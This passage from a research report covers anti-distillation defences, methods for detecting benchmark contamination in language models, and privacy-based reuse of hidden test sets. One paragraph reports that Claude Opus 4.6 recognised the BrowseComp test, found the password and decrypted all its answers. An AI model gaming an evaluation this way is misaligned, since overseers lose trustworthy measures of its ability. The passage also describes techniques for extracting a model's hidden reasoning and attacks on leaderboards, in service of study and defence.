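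Suppose the model would continue with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, and the method adds 1 to the score of "thus". At τ = 1, the probability of "thus" rises to 64%. A reader would hardly notice, but a student trained on millions of such choices might learn less. In the paper's tests on math problems, students trained on the altered text did considerably worse than those trained on ordinary text from a teacher of similar accuracy. Raising λ made the students do even worse but also made the teacher less accurate.

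Later methods make similar changes in other ways. *DOGe* (2025) retrains only the final layer of the teacher so that its ordinary output misleads students. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) uses a small model to remove self-talk from the reasoning and reorder the intermediate conclusions, while keeping the information a human reader needs. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the reasoning could work well.

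None of these methods is guaranteed to work against every student model. A copier might have another model paraphrase the text before training on it, which could remove the word choices meant to harm the student. Some answers are also too short to alter this way. If a copier asks only for grades, as in some of the prompts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek, the teacher's owner cannot make a one-word grade less useful for training without making it less accurate.

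### Different answers for suspected copiers

A company can leave most customers' answers unchanged by altering only those it gives to suspected distillers. The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI calls for this. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic had announced in February that it was developing safeguards to make a model's outputs less useful for distillation.

The result depends on how well the company identifies distillers. If 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, a detector that flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. If all accounts were equally active, more than nine in ten of the altered answers might go to honest customers. Those customers may rely on the subtly worse answers, whereas they would know something was wrong if the company blocked their requests.

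Detection is also hard because distillers hide among ordinary users. SecurityBrief Asia reports that one network of fraudulent accounts mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. A distiller with many accounts could also send the same question through several of them and look for differences in the answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding the model's reasoning avoids this problem, because a student cannot learn from text that the company never releases. Customers still get accurate final answers, usually with a summary of the reasoning.

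*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, the first scored 80.4% and the second scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 percentage points, but the summaries still produced a capable model.

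Distillers responded by getting models to repeat their hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with the later GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. One new defence scans the data the model sends to outside tools, since a distiller could ask the model to write its reasoning there. Another deletes the stored reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, so that the customer can't keep changing the conversation until the model reveals its reasoning.

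Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, says that early evidence suggests a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the measure more precisely as the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which is now 10 to 100 times lower. According to 许, Anthropic combines three kinds of defence:

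- **Limits on access to the reasoning.** With Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, developer accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the model's record of the conversation. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5.
- **Automatic blocking.** A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning, including requests to translate it or to write it between particular tags. Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%.
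- **Higher costs for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, provided that the safeguard responsible has a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an attack began.

A fall of 90 to 99% is large, but it measures how much distillers collected, not how good their models became. It also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic hasn't detected. Even the remaining 1% could be useful. If the reduction applied to whole exchanges, 1% of the 151 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba would be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its smaller model.

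These defences also burden honest users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier would block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and customers would still pay for the blocked requests. Some developers have to update their software for the new restrictions on editing. Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, because distillers had been paying for trillions of tokens. It argues that other companies need similar defences, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model.

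O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works on its own for a long time, the first sign that something is going wrong often appears in its reasoning. A customer who sees only the final actions may notice too late to stop a destructive one.

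## Can anyone tell whether a benchmark was in the training data?

Evaluators worry about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A high score on that benchmark may then reflect recall rather than ability.

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outside auditors look for traces of the benchmark in the model. They use membership inference, the technique attackers use to find out whether a person's record was in the data. It barely works for a single question on a large language model, but it can work for a whole benchmark. Even then, an auditor can put a reliable error rate on the result only if the benchmark involved some random choice before it was published.

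### Scoring one question

Most tests start from the model's loss on a text. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each one. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on a benchmark question suggests that the question was in the training data.

Suppose the five tokens of a short text have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.7. The loss is 1.06, and most of it comes from the fourth token. If training on the text raises that token's probability to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.52. A score called Min-k% Prob uses only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, because a model is unlikely to predict those tokens well unless it was trained on the text. With k = 20, the score falls from 3.91 to 1.20.

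A proverb has a low loss whether or not the model trained on the page that contains it, so other scores correct for how predictable a text is. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression. Another subtracts the loss of a different model on the same text, and a third subtracts the average loss on slightly altered versions of it.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested all five scores on Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Against the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the scores had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.56 on the Pile as a whole. The scores did better on computer code, with AUCs of up to 0.72.

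Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. The models were trained on most texts only about once, as part of an enormous dataset, so each text left little trace. The unseen texts also overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles appeared in it.

An attack that takes much more computation does somewhat better. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the target model's loss on the text resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models to try this on language models with up to a billion weights. Using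 128 reference models for each attack, they reached AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70 on models trained on their data once. Repetition helped the attack, raising the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74 for a small model trained twice on half as much data.

No outside auditor can train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an audit would achieve. AUC is also a poor guide to whether an accusation would be safe. Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring how many training texts an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of unseen ones. Most earlier attacks performed poorly by that measure.

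### The missing comparison

Some studies had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on language models. Hayes and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both attribute these results to the dates of the texts. Those studies had taken their training texts from before a model's cutoff date and their unseen texts from after it. Newer texts mention newer events, so a program could often separate the two groups without using the model.

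Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, argue that the problem goes deeper than careless choices of dates. A false positive occurs when a test raises an alarm about a text that the developer did not use. To know how often this happens for a particular text, an auditor would have to train the model again without it, many times. For a commercial model the auditor has neither the data nor the money, and any substitute has weaknesses:

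- Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they allow an auditor to test only a narrow window of time. The developer may also have collected that source much earlier, in which case none of the texts were in the training data.
- An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts. But final versions differ from drafts, and publication itself changes what other people write.

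Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of publication by imagining that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had not been trained on the books would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it had been trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages, so the test would give a false positive.

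Many benchmarks take questions from professional exams or base them on Wikipedia articles, so a model can know the source without having read the benchmark. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, by Rezaei and Liu (2022), shows that the attacks it studied often mistook close neighbours of a training item for the item itself, which would give an accused developer a good defence in court.

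Zhang and colleagues ask for evidence that would convince a judge. A researcher deciding how far to trust a benchmark score can act on weaker evidence, but still needs to know roughly how often the membership test is wrong.

### Planting something at random

An evaluator can avoid the problem by making a random choice before publication. Suppose the evaluator draws a nine-digit number at random and publishes it with the benchmark. Later, an auditor computes the model's loss on that number and on all the others that the evaluator could have drawn. If the developer did not train on the benchmark, the published number is no more likely than any other to have one of the lowest losses. As Zhang and colleagues prove, a test that raises an alarm only when the published number is among the k lowest therefore satisfies

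false-positive rate ≤ k/N,

where N is how many numbers were possible. With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million. The chance comes from the evaluator's draw instead of from retraining, so the auditor needs only the one model that exists.

Researchers call a planted string like this a canary. The proof requires that the evaluator draw the string uniformly at random and that the string not influence anything else in the training data, which is why a meaningless string works better than a memorable phrase. A canary shows only that the developer trained on a page containing it. A developer could delete the string and keep the questions, or a website could copy the questions without it.

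A watermark is harder to separate from the questions because it is in their wording. The evaluator uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then rewords the text to include more green ones. A model that learns from enough of this text will also produce more green tokens than expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens where about 9 would be expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that the test can succeed when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. A benchmark is usually a far smaller share of a large model's pretraining data, so the test may work better for detecting fine-tuning on the benchmark.

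The evaluator could also write two equally good versions of every question and toss a coin to decide which to publish. A model that has never seen the benchmark should have a lower loss on the published version about half the time. With 1,000 questions, such a model would have a lower loss on 560 or more of the published versions in only about one in 12,000 audits. The test would also flag a model that learned the wording from a website that had copied the questions, which the auditor would want to know about.

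### The order of the questions

Most existing benchmarks have no canary, but their questions do have a published order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this to test benchmarks that are already public. If the order is random, a model that hasn't read the file has no reason to find it more probable than any other. A model that has read the file may have learned which question follows which. The test has three steps:

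1. The auditor divides the file into blocks of neighbouring questions, for example 50 blocks.
2. For each block, the auditor computes the log-probability of the questions in their published order and subtracts the average over many random shuffles.
3. A standard statistical test checks whether the average difference is greater than zero.

Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, plus ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions each. Their contamination test missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven that appeared ten or more times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. In further experiments with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

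They then tested five existing models on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Because they had run nearly 40 tests, they treat even this result as borderline.

The guarantee depends on the published order being random, which auditors often can't check. At least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, seem not to be in random order, because the test flagged them as training data for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and found contamination in every model it tested except the Gemma base model. That conclusion also depends on those benchmarks having a random order. Oren and colleagues ask the makers of future benchmarks to shuffle their questions and state that they have done so.

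The test also needs log-probabilities, which many companies no longer provide. It looks for copies of the whole file with the questions in order, so it could miss questions that a developer mixed into other data one by one.

### Adding up weak evidence

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes testing a whole dataset instead of single texts. The auditor computes several membership scores for each text in the suspected set and in a comparison set that the model has not seen. A simple program learns from part of the data how to combine the scores. A statistical test on the rest then checks whether the combined scores indicate membership more strongly for the suspected set than for the comparison set.

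Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how many questions such a test needs. Let α be the fraction of the benchmark that was in the training data, and let s be the amount by which training on a question shifts its average score, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detection with 5% false positives, the auditor needs about

(2.49/(α·s))²

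questions. An AUC of 0.56, the best that Duan and colleagues found on the whole Pile with the 12-billion-weight model, corresponds to a shift of about 0.21 if the scores follow a bell curve. About 136 questions would then be enough to detect a completely contaminated benchmark. If only a tenth of the questions were in the training data, the auditor would need about 13,600. These figures assume that the auditor already knows the average score of unseen questions. Estimating it from a comparison set of the same size doubles them.

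A result of "no evidence" may therefore mean only that the benchmark was too small. With 1,000 questions and the same shift, an auditor would often miss contamination of less than about 37%. Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula was unreliable at the small sample sizes it sometimes gives, and they suggested simulating the planned test first. In their experiments with a small model, exact copies of questions left the strongest traces and paraphrases left weaker ones.

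Dataset inference still needs a proper comparison set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested it and two related methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 audits were correct. Dataset inference raised false alarms when the suspected and comparison sets differed in content or style. Typical benchmarks were too small for a version that generates its own comparison texts.

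The other method, CoDeC, measures whether showing a model some examples from a dataset helps it predict the rest. Examples usually help with unfamiliar data, but they help less, or hurt, if the model has memorised the dataset. In one set of 32 audits, half on training texts and half on unseen texts from the same sources, CoDeC flagged all 32 as training data, so it was right 16 times. Dataset inference was right 28 times.

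A newer method follows a similar principle but needs only the model's text output. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to predict selected tokens of a document with and without related documents in its prompt, and counts how often the extra documents correct or spoil a prediction. With 100 documents and 16 tokens from each, an audit takes 3,200 requests. The method separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for loss and 0.60 for Min-k%.

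However, all the unseen datasets were newer than the models' training data. Lau and colleagues argue that newer dates alone would not explain why extra documents make predictions worse on the seen datasets. That is reasonable, but the new method may still fail in the same way as CoDeC, which had an AUC of 0.96 in the same comparison but failed when Zarzecki and colleagues gave it unseen texts from the same sources as the training texts.

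An evaluator could make dataset inference much more reliable by writing twice as many questions as necessary, publishing a random half and keeping the rest secret. The secret half would be a fair comparison set. For benchmarks without a secret half, Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's open record of its training data is still better evidence than any statistical test.

An evaluator may also want to remove the contaminated questions and keep the rest. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) does this for several models at once by combining their p-values for each question. It proves a limit on selection errors, but the limit depends on valid p-values, which again require a suitable set of clean questions.

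### Asking the model to finish the question

If a model can recite a benchmark, that is stronger evidence that the benchmark was in its training data. In one common test, the auditor gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese mathematics model, correctly completed 54.6% of the problems in the benchmark MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each, according to earlier research that Anand (2026) discusses in *How Much Is Left Matters*.

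Anand examined how often this test is wrong, using seven other models and problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. All the models were older than the competition, so none could have trained on it. Given the first 80% of a problem, they still reproduced the rest exactly in 6.2% of cases. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. Given only 40% or 60% of a problem, the models produced no exact matches.

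Looser matching made the test less reliable. Some auditors count a continuation as a match if most of its words agree with the original. By that standard, one Qwen model completed 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand suggests checking whether models from other families can finish the same question. When he counted only completions that those models generally failed to produce, the Qwen model's rate was 11.4%, and no model outside its family exceeded 1.6%.

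The test can also miss contamination. Two models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen's mathematics models recited almost nothing that the other model families could not, even though at least one of the original models recited much of the benchmark. Anand suggests that a distilled model might keep the benefit of contamination but lose the wording that reveals it, though his experiments don't establish this.

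### Contamination through reinforcement learning

Developers now make extensive use of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes successful solutions more likely. This doesn't train the model to predict the text of the question, so the model's loss on that text is a poor guide to whether the question was in the training data.

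In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on half the questions from several benchmarks, then tried to identify which half. Loss, one of the usual scores, had an average AUC of 0.51 on one model and 0.53 on another, where 0.5 is chance, even when they computed it on the model's answers instead of the questions.

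A method called Self-Critique asks the model to solve a problem, then to solve it again in a different way. It measures how uncertain the model is about each next token in both solutions. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model may have settled on one path to the answer during training. Self-Critique's developers reported average AUCs of 0.70 and 0.64. Two of the four benchmarks were AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, so the result for each is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Scores like these might help a researcher decide which questions to examine, but they could not establish that any particular question was in the training data.

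*LaRA*, by Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), looks for changes in the model's internal activity, layer by layer. In their tests, it outperformed methods based on the model's outputs, but an auditor needs access to the model's internals to use it.

Reinforcement learning may also hide earlier contamination. Anand cites experiments in which a short round of it concealed traces of questions the model had seen during earlier fine-tuning. Lau and colleagues found that traces of pretraining data mostly survived other kinds of later training, so whether traces remain detectable probably depends on when the contamination happened and what training followed.

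### Finding the answers during the test

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if the benchmark was not in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They distinguish search results that point to a benchmark's files, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that give both the question and the answer.

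Wang and colleagues' main test system found the answers online for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. It answered 97.5% of those correctly, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which it found only links to benchmark files. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how much finding the answers helped. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from another benchmark.

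Encrypting a benchmark's answers doesn't always protect them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test called BrowseComp, found the password in public code and decrypted all 1,266 answers. Anthropic's revised report on the model describes 11 more questions that a team of Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran these questions again, the agents still solved eight. The correction lowered the overall score only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

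This kind of contamination is easier to investigate than the others because the evaluator can record every page the model opens. Membership inference does not help detect it, and DP training does not prevent it, because the answers were never in the training data.

### How DP training affects detection and scores

When the questions are in the training data, DP training limits both what the model gains from them and what an auditor can detect. For a question that occurs in a single training record, DP's limit on telling two inputs apart becomes

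true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

VaultGemma was trained with a guarantee of ε = 2 for each training sequence. At that level, a test with a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 7.4% of the questions that were in the data, and a test with a 0.1% rate can detect at most 0.74%. This limit applies to every test, including one that uses a canary, if the canary occurs in only one training sequence. Failing to detect a single question in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the question was not in the data.

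DP also limits how much the record can improve the model's answer. If the model would answer the question correctly 10% of the time without the record, then with the record it can do so at most 73.9% of the time at ε = 2, or 11.1% at ε = 0.1. At ε = 2, a cautious auditor would struggle to detect the question, but the model could still get much better at answering it. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, however, one answer changes the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

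The guarantee fails for the benchmark as a whole. If its 1,000 questions are in 1,000 separate records, group privacy at ε = 2 allows probabilities to change by a factor of e^2,000, a number with 869 digits. Since no probability can exceed 1, this bound limits neither detection nor the score. With 1% false positives, the limit on detection is 55% for two records and already above 100% for three. Packing ten questions into each record would reduce the factor to e^200, which is still too large to limit either one.

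If the bound is useless, DP doesn't rule out a successful audit, though the audit may still fail. But even under a strict budget, weak traces can add up across questions. Suppose ε is only 0.1 and each question independently leaves as much evidence as DP allows. A test with a 5% false positive rate could detect any single question at most 5.5% of the time. The formula from Shihab and colleagues still gives about 620 questions as enough to detect a fully contaminated benchmark 80% of the time.

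The score can rise in a similar way. DP training still limits how much each record helps with its own question, but the model may learn the benchmark's format, common topics and usual tricks from the other 999. A watermark in the wording of every question may also survive DP training better than a single canary, as radioactive data survived it better than the backdoor watermark in the ownership tests.

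Repeated copies of one question in separate records weaken the guarantee. With ten copies at ε = 2, including the question can change the probability of a training result by a factor of up to about 485 million. Developers can remove exact duplicates before training, but they may miss a paraphrase or a forum post that quotes the question, and each of these counts as another copy.

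## Can a hidden test set be used many times without leaking?

An evaluator can keep test questions out of training data by never publishing them and reporting only scores. But each score depends on the hidden answers, so developers who keep choosing models by score gradually fit the models to that test. Differential privacy suits this problem better than it suits protecting weights, because a test set is a collection of records, one for each question. With enough noise in the scores, no single question affects them much, and they still reflect how well models do on new questions of the same kind. The noise does not stop whoever runs the model from reading the questions.

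### Recovering answers from scores

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, typically publishes the test questions, withholds the answers and scores each list of answers that a participant submits. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant can raise a score on yes/no questions without learning anything about the subject:

1. The attacker submits many random lists of answers.
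2. The attacker keeps the lists that score above half.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the kept lists.

Here is an example with five questions and five random lists.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | Y | N | Y | Y | N | | |
| List 1 | Y | Y | Y | N | N | 60% | Yes |
| List 2 | N | N | Y | N | Y | 40% | No |
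| List 3 | Y | N | N | Y | Y | 60% | Yes |
| List 4 | N | Y | N | Y | N | 40% | No |
| List 5 | N | N | Y | Y | Y | 60% | Yes |
| Majority of kept lists | Y | N | Y | Y | Y | 80% | |

Three lists of answers that each score 60% can score 80% when combined by majority vote. If someone submits random guesses on a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions and keeps the lists that score above 50%, the kept lists would average only 50.6%. After 1,000 submissions, however, their majority vote would score about 61% on the test, but only about 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt prove that the gain over 50% on the test grows at least as fast as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

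In a simulated competition, 4,000 of the 12,000 hidden labels determined the public leaderboard. Under Kaggle's scoring rule, the attack strongly inflated the score on those 4,000 labels but scored near 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle does, doesn't prevent this because the attack tolerates errors of up to 1/√4,000, or about 1.6 percentage points.

A developer who tries many versions of a model and builds on whichever scores best unintentionally does something similar. If the developer fixed 1,000 models before seeing any score, a test of 10,000 questions would measure all of them to within 2.3 points with 95% probability. That calculation fails when the developer uses earlier scores to choose later models, a practice statisticians call adaptive reuse.

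### Why private scores stay accurate

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove that DP prevents this kind of overfitting. A model's true accuracy here means its accuracy on an endless supply of questions from the same source as the test. A simple version of the theorem, which covers only the average score, follows almost directly from the definition:

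1. A developer chooses a model after seeing scores that satisfy DP. The choice is further processing of the scores, so it satisfies DP too.
2. Suppose the evaluator had used a new question from the same source in place of one test question. The probability of choosing any given model would change by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. In that case, the original question would have had no influence on the choice, so the chosen model would get it right as often as any new question.
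4. The model that the developer actually chose can therefore get it right at most e^ε times as often.
5. This holds for every question, so the expected test score is at most e^ε times the expected true accuracy.

At ε = 0.05, a developer whose models have a true accuracy of 50% can expect a test score of at most 52.6%, no matter how they use the earlier scores.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use a stronger version that limits how often large errors occur. If all the scores together satisfy DP with ε ≤ τ and δ = 0, then

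Pr[test score and true accuracy differ by at least τ] ≤ 6e^(−τ²n).

With 10,000 questions and τ = 0.03, this probability is below one in a thousand.

The total privacy budget for all the scores has to be very small, though. In a test of 10,000 questions, one question changes a model's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of one percentage point uses ε = 0.01 per score, so a total budget of 0.03 allows three scores. Each reported score would usually be within six points of the true accuracy, allowing three for the noise and three for overfitting. An evaluator who instead divided the questions into batches and used each batch once could give about 19 scores that were equally close to the true accuracy.

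DP supports more scores than fresh batches do when the test is large enough. Under the tighter rule for adding budgets, the total budget spent on k scores grows roughly with √k, so the number of scores DP supports grows with n², where n is the test size, while the number of fresh batches grows only with n. The test size at which DP overtakes fresh batches depends on constants in the proof. A version of the theorem in *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) needs ε = α/64 for an error of α, which is about 0.0008 for an error of five percentage points. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) gives substantially better constants, so DP overtakes fresh batches at much smaller test sizes than earlier proofs could show.

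### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every score spends budget even when a model hasn't overfitted. The 2015 paper by Dwork and colleagues introduces a method, Thresholdout, that spends it mainly when a model has. The developer has a public set of questions, and the evaluator has a hidden set from the same source. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a limit B on how many times the method may reveal a hidden score. For each model, the program does the following:

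1. It computes the model's accuracy on both sets.
2. It compares the gap between them with T plus some Laplace noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it reports the public score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
4. If the gap is larger, it reports the hidden score with added noise, reduces B by one and draws part of the noise in the threshold again.
5. When B reaches zero, it stops answering.

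Suppose T is four points. If a model scores 80% on the public set and 78% on the hidden one, the developer would normally get the answer 80%, which they already knew. If a model scores 90% and 79%, the developer would get an answer near 79%, and this would use up one unit of B. The procedure satisfies DP with ε = 2B/(σn), however many models pass the check.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on public and hidden sets that each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 features. The labels were random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst looked for features that seemed related to the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. When the analyst reused the hidden set without Thresholdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets. With Thresholdout, the analyst did not overfit to the hidden set, and the reported accuracy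 was valid to within about four percentage points, the threshold used in the experiment. In a second experiment, 20 features were informative about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The settings in these experiments were less strict than the proof requires. The theorem guarantees answers within an error τ if T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4m/β)), where m is the number of models and β is the probability of failure. For 1,000 models, an error of five points and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about seven million hidden questions for each unit of B. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that the method can work on a realistic test, but they cover only one way of overfitting.

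### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, needs no public set. It reports a new score only if the model beats the previous best by at least a fixed step, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point and a previous best of 70%, models that score 62% and 70.4% both get 70% back, while a model that scores 71.2% gets 71%.

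The Ladder adds no noise, so it doesn't satisfy DP. It works by giving very few different answers. With a step of two points, it can report only about 50 improvements, so fewer than 1,000 bits can describe everything it reveals over 1,000 submissions. A thousand exact scores on a 10,000-question test could reveal up to 13,000 bits. For k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best score is provably at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions.

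The Ladder also held up against the random-list attack. Only about seven of 1,000 random lists would be expected to set a new record, so the attacker has few lists to combine. Blum and Hardt then reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets the step automatically. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences in the top ten were too small to be statistically significant.

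Later work found weaknesses in the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a participant who opens a new account for every submission always gets a score, because each account has its own previous best. It also calculates that the proof needs a million questions for an error of one point, although it found no attack as damaging as the proof allows. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes an attack that keeps getting feedback from the Ladder after the original attack would have stopped. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of questions, mostly defeated the new attack. On a test of 10,000 questions, that standard deviation is three points, which could easily hide the difference between two leading models.

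The next table compares how the number of scores grows with n for a fixed error. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, which can be very large.

| Method | Scores that n questions support | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, models fixed in advance | Exponential in n | No model depends on an earlier score |
| Exact scores, adaptive reuse | About n | None |
| Separate noise in each score | About n² | None |
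| Coordinated noise | Exponential in n | Needs impractical computing time |
| Thresholdout | Exponential in n | At most about n² models overfit |
| The Ladder | Exponential in n | Reports only the best score so far |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method can accurately answer more than about n² arbitrary adaptive questions from a test set of n examples. Thresholdout and the Ladder avoid this limit because they give developers less information.

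### Leaderboards with many winners

An analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of severe overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence that reusing a test set causes overfitting. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers are in effect already using the Ladder if they respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best.

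Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, argue that this protection weakens when a leaderboard scores models on several criteria. Suppose one model is excellent at mathematics and poor at law, another is the reverse, and a third is average at both. Each is the best for some users, so a leaderboard that serves them all has to report all three models. With a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed in the worst case grows only with log k. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, the required size grows with √k, as it does when the evaluator has to answer every adaptive question.

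They also attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a program that uses a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. The attacker combined the most successful rules by majority vote, as in the random-list attack. The attack doesn't require seeing the questions in advance, so withholding them would not prevent it.

One version of the leaderboard reported a result only when a router set a new record for the overall score. The other reported a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on one. Each benchmark had 250 trials. On average across benchmarks, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials with the first version and 95.2% with the second. On HELM Lite, which has ten tasks, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%.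 The router did not come first on fresh questions in any trial.

The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. They also propose a version of the Ladder that handles several criteria and uses DP to limit what its updates reveal.

### What private scores do not protect

DP also limits what the scores reveal about the answer to any one question, even to someone who knows all the others. But a model has to receive a question to answer it. When an evaluator sends a hidden test to a company's servers, the company could store all the questions during a single run, and noise in the reported score wouldn't prevent that. In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in which Google DeepMind ran tests in cryptographically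 secured environments to address this problem.

The theorem also guarantees accuracy only for questions from the same source as the test. Training a model on thousands of similar questions raises its accuracy on that kind of question, even if the model gets no better at anything else. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect in ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles. They argue that the performance of leading models still depends on how well their training data covers a subject, and that this produces new forms of contamination. Hiding individual puzzles does not remove the advantage gained by training on similar ones.

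### How private benchmarks ration access

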